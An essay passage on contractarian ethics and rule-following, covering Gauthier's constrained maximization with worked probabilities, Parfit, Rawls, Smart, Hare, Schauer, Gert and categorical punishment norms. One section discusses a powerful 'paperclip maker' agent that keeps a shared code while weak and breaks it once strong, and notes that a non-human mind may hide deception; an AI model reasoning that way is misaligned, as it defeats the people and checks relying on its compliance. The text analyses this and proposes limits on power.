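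Real people cannot read each other perfectly. *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory* (Uzan-Milofsky, 2006) reports Derek Parfit's point that an early version of the argument assumed they could. In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier assumed instead that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but not with certainty.

To find out when constrained maximization pays under this assumption, divide the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0 by three. Exploiting someone is then worth 1, cooperation 2/3, non-cooperation 1/3, and being exploited 0. Three probabilities matter:

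- **p** is the chance that two constrained maximizers recognize each other and cooperate.
- **q** is the chance that a constrained maximizer fails to recognize a cheat who recognizes her, so that he exploits her.
- **r** is the share of constrained maximizers in the population.

Now compare what the two kinds of agent can expect from a meeting with a random member of the population:

1. Both start from the non-cooperative payoff of 1/3.
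2. A constrained maximizer has a chance rp of meeting another one and cooperating, which adds 1/3. She has a chance (1 − r)q of meeting a cheat who fools her, which costs her 1/3. Her expected payoff is 1/3 + rp/3 − (1 − r)q/3.
3. A straightforward maximizer has a chance rq of meeting a constrained maximizer and fooling her, which adds 2/3. His expected payoff is 1/3 + 2rq/3.
4. She does better than he does if rp − (1 − r)q > 2rq, or rp > (1 + r)q.
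5. Dividing both sides by rq gives p/q > (r + 1)/r.

Esmaeili (2021), in *Prisoner's Dilemma in Maximization constrained*, quotes the general condition from Gauthier's text. With u′ for the value of non-cooperation and u″ for the value of cooperation, it is

p/q > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − r)u′/[r(u″ − u′)].

Putting in 1/3 for u′ and 2/3 for u″ gives 2 + (1 − r)/r, which is the same as (r + 1)/r.

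| Share of constrained maximizers | p/q must be more than |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11 |
| 25% | 5 |
| 50% | 3 |
| 90% | 2.1 |
| 100% | 2 |

If half the population complies, constrained maximizers must therefore be more than three times as likely to recognize each other (p) as to be fooled by a cheat (q) in order to do better than cheats. If p is 60 percent and q is 10 percent, constrained maximizers can expect a payoff of about 0.42 and cheats about 0.37. If the cheats get better at deception and q rises to 25 percent, the constrained maximizers' payoff falls to 0.39 and the cheats' rises to 0.42.

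The same formula shows that honesty can be hard to start. If p/q is 6, constrained maximization is the better choice only once more than a fifth of the population has adopted it. Below that share, each person does better by cheating, even though everyone would be better off in an honest population. This is much like the stag hunt, where each hunter's best choice depends on what the other will do. Uzan-Milofsky reports that Gauthier later saw compliance as an assurance game like this one rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

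### Problems with the calculation

The formula treats the other members of the population as fixed. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, objects that Gauthier's argument may therefore apply only to a single rational actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers. If the others are also rational, each agent's choice of disposition depends on the others' choices.

In *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, Mintoff (1993) makes a similar objection and describes another difficulty that arises even if all the agents can read one another. Suppose Ann will cooperate only if she expects Bob to, and Bob will cooperate only if he expects Ann to. Each can see this about the other, but it gives neither a reason to expect cooperation, so they may both wait forever.

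Ann could instead cooperate with anyone who is a constrained maximizer. But if a constrained maximizer is someone who cooperates with constrained maximizers, the definition is circular, and Ann cannot use it to work out what to look for in Bob. Mintoff discusses a suggestion by Richmond Campbell that avoids this problem. Ann can ask whether Bob would return a favour if she had already done her part. The answer does not depend on what Bob expects of her, and she may be able to learn it from how he has treated other people.

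### Why not just seem trustworthy?

The Foole will say that the benefits Gauthier describes come from other people's beliefs. If they think the Foole is honest, they will cooperate with him whether or not he is.

Gauthier's answer depends on how hard it is to pretend. Some evidence suggests that people show signs when they deceive. Capraro and Halpern (2016) mention that deception is associated with bodily signs such as wider pupils, and that professional poker players look for clues in their opponents' behaviour. They suggest that people may cooperate partly because they think others would sense that they intended to defect.

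Constrained maximizers also have reason to get better at detecting cheats. Esmaeili quotes Gauthier's view that if constraint seems irrational to people who are easily fooled, their real mistake is neglecting this skill. But cheats have just as much reason to get better at hiding, and the argument doesn't guarantee that detection will improve faster than hiding. An agent whose mind works very differently from a human's may also have no telltale signs that humans can read.

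The Foole also has more than two options. As Mintoff notes, constrained maximization could be better than straightforward maximization without being the best disposition available. A shrewder Foole could deal honestly with anyone likely to see through him and cheat only the gullible. He would get 2/3 from the people he could not fool and 1 from the people he could. This strategy becomes riskier if his victims can warn others, but then much of his reason to be honest is the fear of losing future partners, as it is in repeated dealings.

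Gauthier's argument is therefore strongest in small communities where people know each other well, and weakest where a skilled liar can move on to new victims. It also implies that the liar has less reason to be honest with a trusting person than with a suspicious one, though most people would think the trusting person's vulnerability makes the fraud worse.

### Does a rational disposition make the act rational?

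Suppose the Foole accepts all this and becomes a constrained maximizer. He and his neighbour agree to help each other with their harvests. After she has helped him bring in his, she falls ill and decides to leave the district, so she will never be able to reward or punish him. Why should he keep his promise now?

Gauthier replies that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it. The Foole got his neighbour's help only because she could see that he would return it. Over his life, he can expect to do better as someone who keeps such promises than as someone who reconsiders them once he has what he wanted.

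Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that this step does not always hold. He imagines a robber who threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him wildly irrational for a short time, so that the robber's threats no longer affect him. Taking the drug is rational, but that does not make the man's behaviour under its influence rational.

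The example refutes the general principle, so Gauthier needs a reason to treat promises differently. According to Uzan-Milofsky, he later drew on the philosopher Ned McClennen's idea of resoluteness. A resolute agent adopts the best plan available and then carries it out, because a plan that she would abandon halfway was never available to her. Unlike the drugged man, she understands what she is doing and can approve of it. But by harvest time the Foole has already received his neighbour's help and cannot lose it by breaking his promise, so if being rational means getting the most from this point on, he should stay at home.

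The stability of a code may not depend much on who is right about the word "rational", because an agent that really has the disposition will help with the harvest whether or not philosophers call that rational. The dispute matters more if agents can drop a disposition as soon as acting on it would leave them worse off. Neighbours who know that the Foole can do this have no reason to trust him.

A larger gap lies between keeping real promises and following Gauthier's morality, which consists of rules that people would have agreed to in a bargain that never took place. My neighbours can find out whether I return a ladder when I said I would, but they are much less likely to find out, or even ask, whether I would honour an imaginary bargain among everyone in the country. Self-interest gives me a reason to develop the dispositions that others look for, and these may be dispositions to follow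 the local rules, whether those rules are good or bad.

Gauthier tries to exclude bad rules by distinguishing two kinds of compliance. A broadly compliant person cooperates on any terms that leave her better off than she would be without cooperation. A narrowly compliant person cooperates only on terms that are nearly fair and waste almost nothing. If others know that someone is broadly compliant, they will offer her very little, so Gauthier thinks it rational to be narrowly compliant. The trader who puts up with a raid in every third round is broadly compliant, and would do better if the paperclip maker knew that the trader would refuse to cooperate on those terms.

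But the paperclip maker could also be stubborn, disposed to reject any code that does not allow it a raid in every third round. Unless only fair-minded agents can commit themselves in this way, stubbornness will not reliably produce fair terms. Gauthier's proviso about the starting point was meant to help here, but it has its own difficulties.

Gauthier later treats the parties as rational cooperators, which avoids the conflict between keeping the code and acting rationally. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, this depends on a different account of rational action. The Foole, however, can reply that this is not what he meant by rationality. Uzan-Milofsky argues that Gauthier's shift from individual to mutual advantage already contains the demand for impartiality that Gauthier was trying to derive. The objection seems largely right, though a person who already wants to live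 on cooperative terms may still find Gauthier's account a good description of how to do so.

### An agent that does not need the others

All these arguments depend on the agent having something to lose. Hobbes says nobody can defend himself by his own strength alone, but the Foole asked about someone who could.

The formula for repeated dealings shows what happens as an agent becomes more powerful. Suppose the paperclip maker still gets 2 from the code and 3 from a surprise raid, but after cooperation ends it gets d in each round instead of 1. It keeps the code only if

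δ ≥ (3 − 2)/(3 − d).

When d is 1, the minimum discount factor is the familiar 1/2. If the paperclip maker builds better defences and d rises to 1.8, the discount factor must be at least 0.83. If d reaches 2, it must be 1. Above 2, no discount factor is high enough, because the paperclip maker does better without cooperation. It would also gain nothing by becoming a constrained maximizer, because it has no use for the partners this disposition would attract.

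Weaker agents can respond by joining forces. Three neighbours who could not resist the paperclip maker alone might together hold d below 2. This is a version of Hobbes's point about allies, and it gives the neighbours a reason to defend even a member they dislike. The alliance fails once the paperclip maker is stronger than all of them together or can buy off enough of them.

An agent may also keep a code while it is weak and plan to break it once it is strong. Compliance is its best choice for now, so the others could learn little from its good behaviour about what it will do later. If they foresee the change, they may refuse to trade with the agent or attack it early, and it may then have less reason to comply even now. The parties could try to avoid this by agreeing to limit how much power any of them may gather, and by checking that the limits are kept while they can still enforce them.

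Hobbes adds that a successful rebel teaches others to rebel in the same way. This should worry a human king, who must sleep, grow old and rely on guards, but it would worry an agent without such weaknesses much less. An agent that is strong enough has no self-interested reason to keep the code. It might still keep it because it cares about the others or about keeping its word, but then its own objectives, rather than the agreement, protect the others.

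### Who pays for punishment

Even when agents need one another, someone has to punish those who break the code. Gauthier's constrained maximizers are supposed to exclude cheats from the benefits of cooperation, but Uzan-Milofsky thinks Gauthier says too little about how they would do this and what burdens it would impose.

Uzan-Milofsky gives the example of athletes who have all agreed not to take steroids. One of them suspects that a rival will break the agreement. He would like to stay clean against the honest athletes and take steroids only against the cheat, but they are all in the same race, so if he takes steroids he cheats the honest athletes too. Taxes raise the same problem, since a person cannot withhold only the part of a payment that would benefit tax evaders. It is also hard to stop an evader from using a road or a lighthouse. If the honest have to build an expensive system to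 exclude cheats, she argues, Gauthier has not improved much on Hobbes's sovereign.

An example in Gauthier's 1983 lecture, adapted from the political scientist Russell Hardin, helps show why people may not want to pay for such a system. Each of ten people can spend $5 on something that gives each of the ten a $1 benefit. If everyone pays, each gets $10 in benefits for $5. But if n other people pay, someone who does not pay gains n dollars, and someone who does gains n + 1 − 5, or n − 4. Each person therefore does better by not paying, and if they all reason this way, they get nothing.

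Now suppose the $5 is the cost of catching a thief, and each of the ten people gains $1 because the capture deters other thieves. Catching him is worth $10 to the group, but whoever does it alone loses $4, so everyone would rather someone else did it. Agreeing to ban theft has removed one dilemma but created another over who will enforce the ban.

Groups often leave enforcement to the victim, who has the strongest motive. This is unreliable, because thieves can choose victims who are too weak or too poor to pursue them. A victim may also have reasons to let a violation go. For example, if the trader retaliates forever against a raid, its own payoff falls from 2 to 1 in every round. Both agents would do better to make peace after the raid and start again. If the paperclip maker expects this, the threat of permanent retaliation won't deter it.

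A code can deal with these problems by making enforcement a duty. The ten people could take turns catching thieves, or they could each pay 50 cents whenever someone has to catch one, which would still leave each of them 50 cents better off. The trader's neighbours could require it to carry out a fixed punishment before resuming trade, which would make the threat more believable.

Someone must then enforce the duty to enforce, and so on, but the cost can shrink at each step. A person who refuses to pay gains only 50 cents, so a small penalty is enough to deter him if the others are sure to notice. If thieves rob him, the others can even save money by punishing him, since they can decline to help him recover his goods. This works less well for benefits that nobody can withhold, such as the safety he gains when thieves are afraid.

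A duty to punish violators strengthens a bad code as effectively as a good one. The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 required ordinary citizens in the United States to help capture people who had escaped from slavery, and penalized those who obstructed their capture. A conscientious person might well have broken this law while obeying the others.

Enforcers can also make mistakes or take revenge. In the same chapter of *Leviathan*, Hobbes allows punishment only to correct the offender or to guide others, and requires people to pardon offenders who repent and give some security for the future. He also holds that nobody is fit to judge his own case, so people who disagree about whether someone broke a rule must submit to an arbitrator. If the trader could decide alone that the paperclip maker had raided it, the trader could use the duty to punish as an excuse for its own raid.

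## Rules of thumb and binding rules

Hobbes's Foole breaks agreements to benefit himself. Someone can also break a rule in good faith because they judge, sometimes correctly, that following it would do more harm than good in a particular case. Whether a party to a shared code may act on that judgment depends on whether the rule is a rule of thumb or a binding rule.

A rule of thumb is a simple rule that usually gives the right answer, though its users know it will sometimes fail. For example, someone who follows the rule "take an umbrella if the morning is grey" can ignore it after reading a reliable forecast of a dry day. A binding rule is one that an agent may not break merely because doing so looks better in a particular case. It can have exceptions, but agents may not add their own. A speed limit can exempt ambulances and still bind other drivers.

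Driving on the left in Britain is a convention, since each driver has reason to do it because the others do. It is also a law, meaning a rule that a recognized authority makes and its officials enforce.

| | Usual reason to follow it | Who may set it aside |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule of thumb** | It usually gives the right answer | Whoever is using it |
| **Convention** | Other people follow it | Anyone, though departing from it alone is usually costly |
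| **Law** | An authority has made it | A legislature or court with the power to do so |
| **Binding rule in a shared code** | The parties have agreed to it and rely on it | The parties together, or someone they have authorized |

### Rawls on summaries and practices

*Two Concepts of Rules* (Rawls, 1955), written long before *A Theory of Justice*, describes two ways to understand a rule. Rawls was defending utilitarianism, which judges conduct by how much good it produces overall, against the charge that it cannot explain why people should keep their promises.

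On the summary view, a rule is a record of past decisions. In Rawls's example, someone has to decide whether to tell a fatally ill person what his illness is. He judges that an honest answer would do more harm than good, and after several similar cases he adopts a rule of not telling. The rule saves time and helps him avoid mistakes, but anyone may ask whether the earlier decisions were right and whether the rule suits a particular patient. People who could work out the best action effortlessly and without error would not need such rules.

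On the practice view, rules define an activity. Without the rules of baseball, a person could still swing a piece of wood but could not strike out. A batter who asks for a fourth strike because it would be best on the whole this time has misunderstood what he is doing. He can argue that baseball would be a better game with four strikes, but that is a proposal to change the rules.

Rawls thought that promising was a practice of this kind. Some defenders of utilitarianism had argued that people should keep promises because each broken promise weakens general trust. The philosopher W. D. Ross replied that one broken promise often does the practice little damage. If a son makes a promise to his dying father about the family estate and nobody else knows of it, breaking it does no damage at all, yet the son still seems bound. Rawls's answer can be set out in steps:

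1. Promises are useful because they settle in advance what someone will do, so that other people can plan.
2. They could not do this if the person who promised were free to weigh the case afresh when the time came.
3. The practice therefore does not accept "breaking it was best on the whole" as an excuse, and someone who offers that excuse has not understood what a promise is.
4. The son may still ask whether the practice should change. But if it allowed sons to reconsider, dying fathers could no longer obtain the kind of promise they want, so he has good reason to leave it as it is.

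On this account, the good that promising does justifies the practice, which then determines what the son should do. The practice allows some excuses, possibly including that keeping the promise would have had extremely severe consequences.

Rawls explains convincingly what a promise is, but less convincingly what the son should do. MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics Handout 16* points out that even if it makes no sense to ask whether a fourth strike is justified, one can still ask whether to throw the child the ball again. Likewise, the son can admit that he promised and has no accepted excuse, and still wonder whether to hand over the money. Rawls also thought that practices define relatively few of the actions in moral life. People can kill one another whether or not there is a rule against it, so the practice view does not explain why a ban on killing should be binding.

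### Smart's charge of rule-worship

The philosopher J. J. C. Smart (1956), in *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism*, held that moral rules are only rules of thumb. Suppose following a rule gives the best results in 99 percent of cases. If we have worked out that the present case is an exception, and we are sure our reasoning is impartial, Smart thinks obeying the rule anyway is "superstitious rule-worship". He compares it to sailors steering by an almanac that is right 99 percent of the time, even after they have correctly calculated their position by a better method.

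Smart accepts that people should often follow the rule without calculating. Someone who sees a stranger drowning has no time to calculate. Someone considering divorce will probably exaggerate his own unhappiness and underestimate the harm to his children. A sailor who is likely to make arithmetic mistakes may do better to trust the almanac.

When a sailor's calculation disagrees with the almanac, he should trust his own answer only if his method is more reliable than the almanac, however sure he feels. Suppose the question is whether the ship is north of a reef. The almanac is right 99 percent of the time on such yes-or-no questions, the sailor is right 95 percent of the time, and their errors are unrelated. The chance that only the almanac is right is 0.99 × 0.05, or 4.95 percent, and the chance that only the sailor is right is 0.01 × 0.95, or 0.95 percent. So when they disagree, the almanac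 is right about 84 percent of the time. This calculation does not answer Smart's objection, which concerns someone who really is more reliable.

Smart's example of a promise is harsher than Rawls's. He imagines promising a dying friend on a desert island that he will give the friend's fortune to a jockey club. After his rescue, he sees that a hospital could do more good with the money, and nobody else knows about the promise. He thinks the rational choice is to give it to the hospital, although he suspects that in practice he would keep his word. He adds that if the truth came out, other people would be right to condemn him, because condemning broken promises is useful even when breaking one was for the best.

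Smart thinks even the rule of the road gives drivers a reason to keep left only because it helps them predict what other drivers will do. In a country of anarchists who always did the opposite of what they were told, a sensible driver would keep right despite a rule to keep left.

### Hare's two levels of moral thinking

In *Moral Conflicts*, R. M. Hare (1978) agreed with Smart about what makes an action right, and also thought people should usually follow simple rules without calculating. But Smart thought emotional attachment to rules bordered on superstition, while Hare wanted it firmly built into people's characters. Hare distinguished two levels of moral thinking. At the critical level, a person considers a situation in full detail and looks for a judgment she could accept in any party's place. At the intuitive level, she follows fairly simple principles that her upbringing has made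 second nature.

Hare imagines an "archangel", with superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses, who would need only critical thinking. At the other extreme is a "prole" (a name he takes from George Orwell's *1984*), who cannot think critically and has to get his principles from others. Real people are a mixture of the two. They should use critical thinking to choose their principles and to settle conflicts between them, but should mostly act on those principles without reconsidering them.

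Seat belts show why this can be rational. If wearing one reduces the risk of injury in 95 percent of severe collisions and increases it in 5 percent, a driver should make a rule of wearing one. The rare case of someone who would have been thrown clear of a burning car without a belt is no argument against the rule. Hare also thinks that people under pressure "cook" their reasoning. Someone in trouble easily persuades himself that a lie will do him a great deal of good and hardly hurt anyone.

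People with well-trained consciences will feel bad about breaking a moral principle even when they are justified. Hare pictures himself smuggling a woman out of East Germany in his luggage and lying to the guards. He is sure that he ought to lie but still feels guilty, and he thinks he would be a worse man if he felt no guilt. This is why he dislikes the term "rules of thumb" for moral principles, since an engineer can drop a rule of thumb without guilt.

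This is a good defence of attachment to moral rules, but it leaves open when to override one. Hare says that this depends on how far each person can trust his own thinking, and that philosophy cannot settle it. But a person who can rationalise a lie can just as easily rationalise trusting his own judgement, and the people relying on him have no way to check.

### Schauer on rules that outrun their purposes

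The legal scholar Frederick Schauer explains in *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991) how a rule can carry weight even where following it does not serve its purpose. A minimum driving age of sixteen is meant to keep irresponsible drivers off the road. It is over-inclusive because it also excludes some responsible fifteen-year-olds, and under-inclusive because it lets some reckless adults drive. An official who treated the age limit as a rule of thumb would let a careful fifteen-year-old drive. If the rule is what Schauer calls entrenched, her age is itself a reason to refuse, however well she drives.

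In a third, intermediate approach, an official decides each case on its merits but counts the value of having a rule as one of them. Smart takes this kind of approach, since he tells people to consider whether breaking a promise will weaken general trust.

One of Schauer's two main reasons for entrenching a rule is that it may reduce the total number of mistakes. If officials who follow a rule make six mistakes in a thousand decisions, and would make ten by using their own judgment, the rule is better even though each of the six looks foolish on its own. In other cases judgment can lead to fewer mistakes, depending on who is deciding and what they are deciding.

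The other reason is that rules divide power. A police officer may be right that an unauthorized wiretap would do more good than harm in one case. But if she may act on that belief, she has the power to revise the rule as well as to apply it. Similarly, the US Constitution sets a minimum age of thirty for senators, and Congress may not raise it to thirty-five by itself, even if that would be an improvement.

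The officer and the people who made the rule can therefore have conflicting reasons. It may be rational for her to break the rule and for them to punish her, even if she turns out to have been right. The legal philosopher Larry Alexander calls the divergence between rules and their rationales "the gap". It has seemed impossible to close, though *Larry Alexander and “the Gap”* (Hurd, 2018) offers some grounds for thinking that it could be closed.

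Schauer notes that people find it hard to punish someone whose violation turned out well. A society could instead excuse such violations and impose enormous penalties for those that turned out badly. An officer who was 90 percent sure of her judgment would then still face a one in ten chance of such a penalty, and would probably obey the rule.

In a shared code, the parties both make the rules and live under them. Each wants the others to treat the rules as entrenched but will sometimes be in the officer's position.

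### Gert's publicly allowed exceptions

Bernard Gert, in *How common morality relates to business and the professions*, describes a way for rules to bind without being absolute. He thinks that nearly everyone already accepts ten moral rules, including "do not kill", "do not deceive" and "keep your promises". To find out whether breaking one of them is justified, a person takes two steps:

1. She describes the violation using only its morally relevant features, such as which rule it breaks, what harms it causes and prevents, and whether there is an emergency. It doesn't matter whether the person who benefits is her friend.
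2. She estimates what would happen if everyone knew that this kind of violation was allowed, and compares this with what would happen if everyone knew that it was not.

In Gert's terms, people act arrogantly when they break a rule but would not be willing for everyone to know that such violations are allowed. Breaking a trivial promise to help an injured person passes this test, but Smart's gift to the hospital probably fails it. If everyone knew that survivors could redirect a dead friend's money whenever they found a better use for it, dying people could not count on promises about how their money would be used. Keeping the gift secret does not help, because the test depends on what would happen if everyone knew that such violations were allowed.

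*Common Morality*, Stratton-Lake's (2005) review of Gert's book of the same name, explains how Gert justifies the moral system as a whole. Gert asks what rational people would endorse if they wanted to agree with all other moral agents and could use only beliefs that every rational person shares. This is close to a social contract, but it does not always produce a single answer, because Gert accepts that impartial and well-informed people may rank harms differently or disagree about how others would behave if a violation were allowed.

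### From private habit to shared commitment

Hutchins describes how a private rule of thumb could become part of a code. Agents first judge particular actions by how these affect them. They generalize the judgments into simple rules that they can explain to others, and then negotiate a code from those rules. This creates a puzzle:

1. The parties choose a rule because following it usually has good results, and they know that it will sometimes fail.
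2. An agent who knows that a rule of thumb fails in the present case has good reason to set it aside.
3. Once the parties adopt the rule, each gives something up because it expects the others to comply.
4. They cannot count on one another if each may set the rule aside whenever its own judgment favours doing so.
5. So no party may drop the rule on its own judgment, even when that judgment is correct.

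The parties seem to have chosen the rule only for its usual results, yet they must follow it even when they know the results will be bad.

Private habits do not raise this problem. A woman makes it a rule not to answer work messages after nine at night, because her tired replies are often rude. One evening a colleague stranded at an airport messages her, and she answers. Nobody was relying on her silence, and only the first two premises apply. If she judges urgency poorly, she might do better to be strict, but she can still change the habit whenever she likes.

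A promise to a friend is different. Tom has promised to help Maya move house on Saturday, so she has cancelled her removal van. On Friday a food bank asks for his help, and he could do slightly more good there, even after counting the trouble to Maya. By Smart's reasoning, he should go to the food bank. But if Maya had known that Tom keeps promises only until something better turns up, she would have kept her booking. Tom can ask her to release him, and she would not expect him to ask first if he had to rush a neighbour to hospital.

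Unlike Maya and Tom, who care about each other, the logging firm and the conservation trust are rivals. They agree that the firm will fell no more than 100 trees a year, because the forest usually replaces about that many, and in return the trust will stop obstructing the firm. After a wet spring, the firm's forester correctly concludes that felling 120 would do no harm. The trust can count stumps but can't easily check his reasoning.

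Smart discusses a similar case, in which a gardener secretly waters his flowers during a drought despite a ban. He sees arguments on both sides as long as most people are not utilitarians. He argues that in a society of utilitarians nobody would water, because what was rational for one would be rational for all. This argument relies on people having the same aim, but the firm wants timber and the trust wants old trees, so they disagree about which results are better. If each could break the agreement whenever that served its own aim, they would be in the same position as before they made it.

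They would have trouble even if both sincerely tried to judge whether extra felling was harmless. Suppose it is harmless in one year out of ten, and the firm always recognizes that year but also mistakes two of the other nine for harmless ones. Extra felling earns the firm $1,000 each time, and each mistake costs the trust $4,000. Over ten years, the firm would gain $3,000 from using its own judgment and the trust would lose $8,000. The firm's gain would not cover the trust's loss, so the strict limit is better for them overall, even though the firm forgoes $1,000 in the harmless year.

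The result would change if an independent forester who made no mistakes could approve cutting above the limit. The firm would gain $1,000 over the ten years and the trust would lose nothing, so both could accept an exception that required her approval, as long as her fees were less than $1,000 and the firm paid them. They could also agree that the firm may exceed the limit to cut a firebreak when a wildfire is approaching. Both would be willing to make that exception public, and the trust could check afterwards whether there had been a fire.

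The puzzle depends on the second premise, which is true only of an agent whose sole reason for following a rule is that it probably gives the right answer. The firm has another reason, because the trust gave something up in return for the limit. That reason still applies after a wet spring. It may not outweigh a human life, but being right about the trees is not enough to override it.

A firm that is certain it is right, and that nobody will ever find out, remains a difficult case. These arguments don't show that felling the extra trees would be irrational for such a firm, and Schauer's account allows that it might be rational. But felling them would be unfair even if the forest came to no harm, because the firm would be taking the benefits of the agreement while making a secret exception that the trust would never have accepted.

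A rule of thumb can therefore become part of a shared code while remaining simple and imperfect. The parties still decide whether to keep or change it based on its usual results. If the forest regularly replaces 120 trees, the firm can propose a higher limit for next year, but it can no longer make that change alone. If the firm has to exceed the limit in an emergency that the agreement did not foresee, it should tell the trust promptly and be ready to make up for the loss. Nobody has these duties after ignoring a private rule, such as one about umbrellas.

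## Why simple, easily stated rules help different agents cooperate

The rules people agree on are often much cruder than the problems they deal with. The firm and the trust settled on 100 trees a year, though they could have agreed on a more accurate limit that rose after a wet spring and fell after a dry one. A varying limit would have failed less often, giving the firm fewer good reasons to break it.

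For a shared code, a rule is simple if the parties can apply it using a few facts that all of them can check. For example, "Do not fell trees within fifty metres of the river" is simple, while "Do not fell trees where the harm would outweigh the benefit" is about as short but takes a lot of knowledge and judgement to apply.

### A hundred felling decisions

Suppose the firm and the trust face 100 felling decisions a year. An ideal agreement on each is worth 10 to the two parties together, but negotiating it uses up 3 of that value. They could instead adopt a simple rule, which uses up 0.1 each time they apply it. The rule gives the ideal result, worth 10, in 90 ordinary cases and a poor result, worth 2, in ten unusual ones.

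They could also follow the rule in ordinary cases and negotiate the unusual ones. They would then have to check whether each decision was unusual, losing a further 0.2 each time.

| Procedure | Value of the results | Costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Negotiate every case** | 1,000 | 300 | 700 |
| **Follow the rule** | 920 | 10 | 910 |
| **Follow the rule, but negotiate the unusual cases** | 1,000 | 60 | 940 |
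| **The same, but also dispute 20 ordinary cases** | 1,000 | 120 | 880 |

The rule does much better than constant negotiation even though it gives a poor result one time in ten. Allowing exceptions adds another 30 a year if the parties use them honestly. But each argument over an ordinary case that somebody claims is unusual subtracts 3, so ten such arguments a year cancel that gain.

The plain rule would do worse than negotiating every case if 37 of the 100 decisions were unusual, or if the loss from negotiating were less than 0.9 per decision. The totals also do not show who bears the losses. If all ten poor results fall on the trust, it may reject a rule that is better for the two parties together.

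Levine and colleagues think people face this kind of choice constantly. Talking through every case with everyone affected usually takes more time, information and goodwill than people have, so they settle on standards they can reuse.

*The veil and the deal*, a 2026 commentary on their theory, proposes two cues by which people recognize that a situation calls for a rule rather than a deal. The first is how much harm it does when people fail to coordinate. In road traffic or medical triage, trading preferences case by case would be reckless, because everyone's result depends on what all the others do. The second is how public the setting is. Friends expect consideration because they know one another's preferences, but strangers in a library don't have that knowledge and expect quiet.

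Both cues fit the arithmetic, since strangers find it harder to negotiate and mistakes in traffic can have serious consequences. They are still proposals. The commentary suggests testing them, for example by raising the penalties in a traffic simulation and seeing whether participants stop negotiating and start looking for a rule.

### Proposing, comparing and teaching rules

Simple rules also save effort when the parties are choosing a code. Suppose five yes-or-no facts could affect whether the firm may fell a tree: whether the tree is near the river, on a steep slope, diseased, over a hundred years old, or in use by nesting birds. These facts combine into 32 kinds of case. If a code could permit or forbid felling separately in each kind, the parties would have more than four billion codes to choose from, compared with ten if they considered only rules that depend on a single fact.

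Hutchins adds that agents predict the effects of a proposed rule largely by thought experiment, which is unreliable, and that enforcing any rule takes resources. He concludes that the best code is as simple as possible and contains only the prohibitions and duties supported by strong evidence.

Newcomers also have to learn the code. In *Norms emerge through iterated learning*, Partington, Kamtekar and Nichols (2025) study what happens when each learner teaches the next what they understood. They argue that weak biases in how people teach and draw inferences can explain the origin of rules that forbid or require actions. For example, a father might tell his daughter to keep out of the wood in spring because the paths are muddy. She takes this as a ban and later teaches it to her children as one. If short, definite rules survive such retelling better than qualified ones, codes will become simpler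 even if nobody intends it.

People may also learn rules in an all-or-nothing way. Neuroscience News reports on experiments by Douglas Guilbeault, Spencer Caplan and Charles Yang in which participants tried to match their behaviour to that of others in a social network. The participants followed a two-stage process in which they treated conventions as categories, rather than simply imitating the people they met or calculating the best response.

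Yang had earlier proposed that children learning a language adopt a rule covering N items only if it has no more than N/ln N exceptions. A rule covering 100 items could therefore have at most 21 exceptions. If the same threshold applied to 100 felling decisions, a newcomer could pick up a rule with ten exceptions by watching others, but not one with 30.

This argument's weak point is its assumption that a few terms are enough for an agreement. As with the nesting ban and the timber road, a party that would refuse a rule offered alone may accept it as part of a package. Simplifying a code can remove the terms that the parties would have traded, so the simplest code that everyone will accept may have quite a few clauses.

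### Responding to the same violation

Without a sovereign, the members of a group often have to punish violations together. One customer who boycotts a dishonest shop achieves little, and one neighbour who confronts a violent man may get hurt, so each member wants to act only if the others will.

DeScioli and Kurzban (2013), in *A solution to the mysteries of morality*, argue that moral condemnation helps bystanders choose the same side in a dispute. If bystanders each backed their own friends, they could end up in a large and evenly matched fight. If they always backed the stronger person, that person could exploit everyone else. They can avoid both problems by choosing sides based on what the disputants did, not who they are. For example, they would oppose a man who stole a boat but support him if someone later stole from him.

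This only works if the bystanders classify the action in the same way. Hoffman, Yoeli and colleagues (2018) use a mathematical model in *Why norms are categorical* to show why some rules make this easier than others. In one example, two governments decide separately whether to impose sanctions on a ruler, and each gets the following payoffs.

| | The other imposes sanctions | The other does not |
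|---|---|---|
| **Impose sanctions** | 4 | 0 |
| **Do nothing** | 2 | 4 |

With these payoffs, a government should impose sanctions only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other will. Now suppose the rule is to punish any ruler who kills more than 1 percent of his citizens. Each government makes its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the deaths, and the rule breaks down as follows:

1. A government whose estimate is exactly 1 percent cannot tell whether the other's is higher or lower, so it thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the other will act.
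2. Imposing sanctions is then worth 2 on average and doing nothing is worth 3, so it does nothing. It also does nothing if its estimate is very slightly above 1 percent.
3. The other government reasons in the same way, so each now expects the other to act only at some higher estimate, such as 1.1 percent.
4. A government whose estimate is 1.1 percent is then just as unsure as before, and it does nothing either.
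5. The threshold keeps rising until neither government ever imposes sanctions.

If the governments needed less than 50 percent confidence, the threshold would fall instead, and they would end up punishing everybody. When Hoffman and colleagues simulated populations that copied successful strategies, thresholds drifted this way until everyone always punished or nobody ever did.

A rule against chemical weapons has no such borderline. Suppose 20 percent of rulers use them and each government's inspectors are wrong 5 percent of the time. If a government's inspectors find traces, it can be 79 percent sure that the other government's inspectors found them too, so imposing sanctions is worth about 3.2 and doing nothing about 2.4. If its inspectors find nothing, it sees only a 6 percent chance that the other government will act, so it does nothing. In neither case is a government's estimate of the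 chance that the other will act close to 50 percent.

Hoffman and colleagues argue that governments can sustain a rule against chemical weapons more easily than one against killing too many civilians, and that the chemical weapons rule still prevents some deaths. This could explain why President Obama considered attacking Syria over chemical weapons after doing little about roughly 100,000 civilian deaths, a response critics thought inconsistent.

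People may also rely on categories for a simpler reason, which is that categories are easier to notice, remember and describe. Hoffman and colleagues accept that this matters but doubt that it is the full explanation, because governments keep to categories even when the stakes are high and they have plenty of time to think. Unlike the simpler explanation, their theory predicts that people should rely on categories more when they punish together than when they act alone. In *The Emergence of Categorical Norms*, Yoeli, Dalkiran and colleagues accordingly predict that people will pay less attention to the size of a harm when punishing someone than when protecting their own money.

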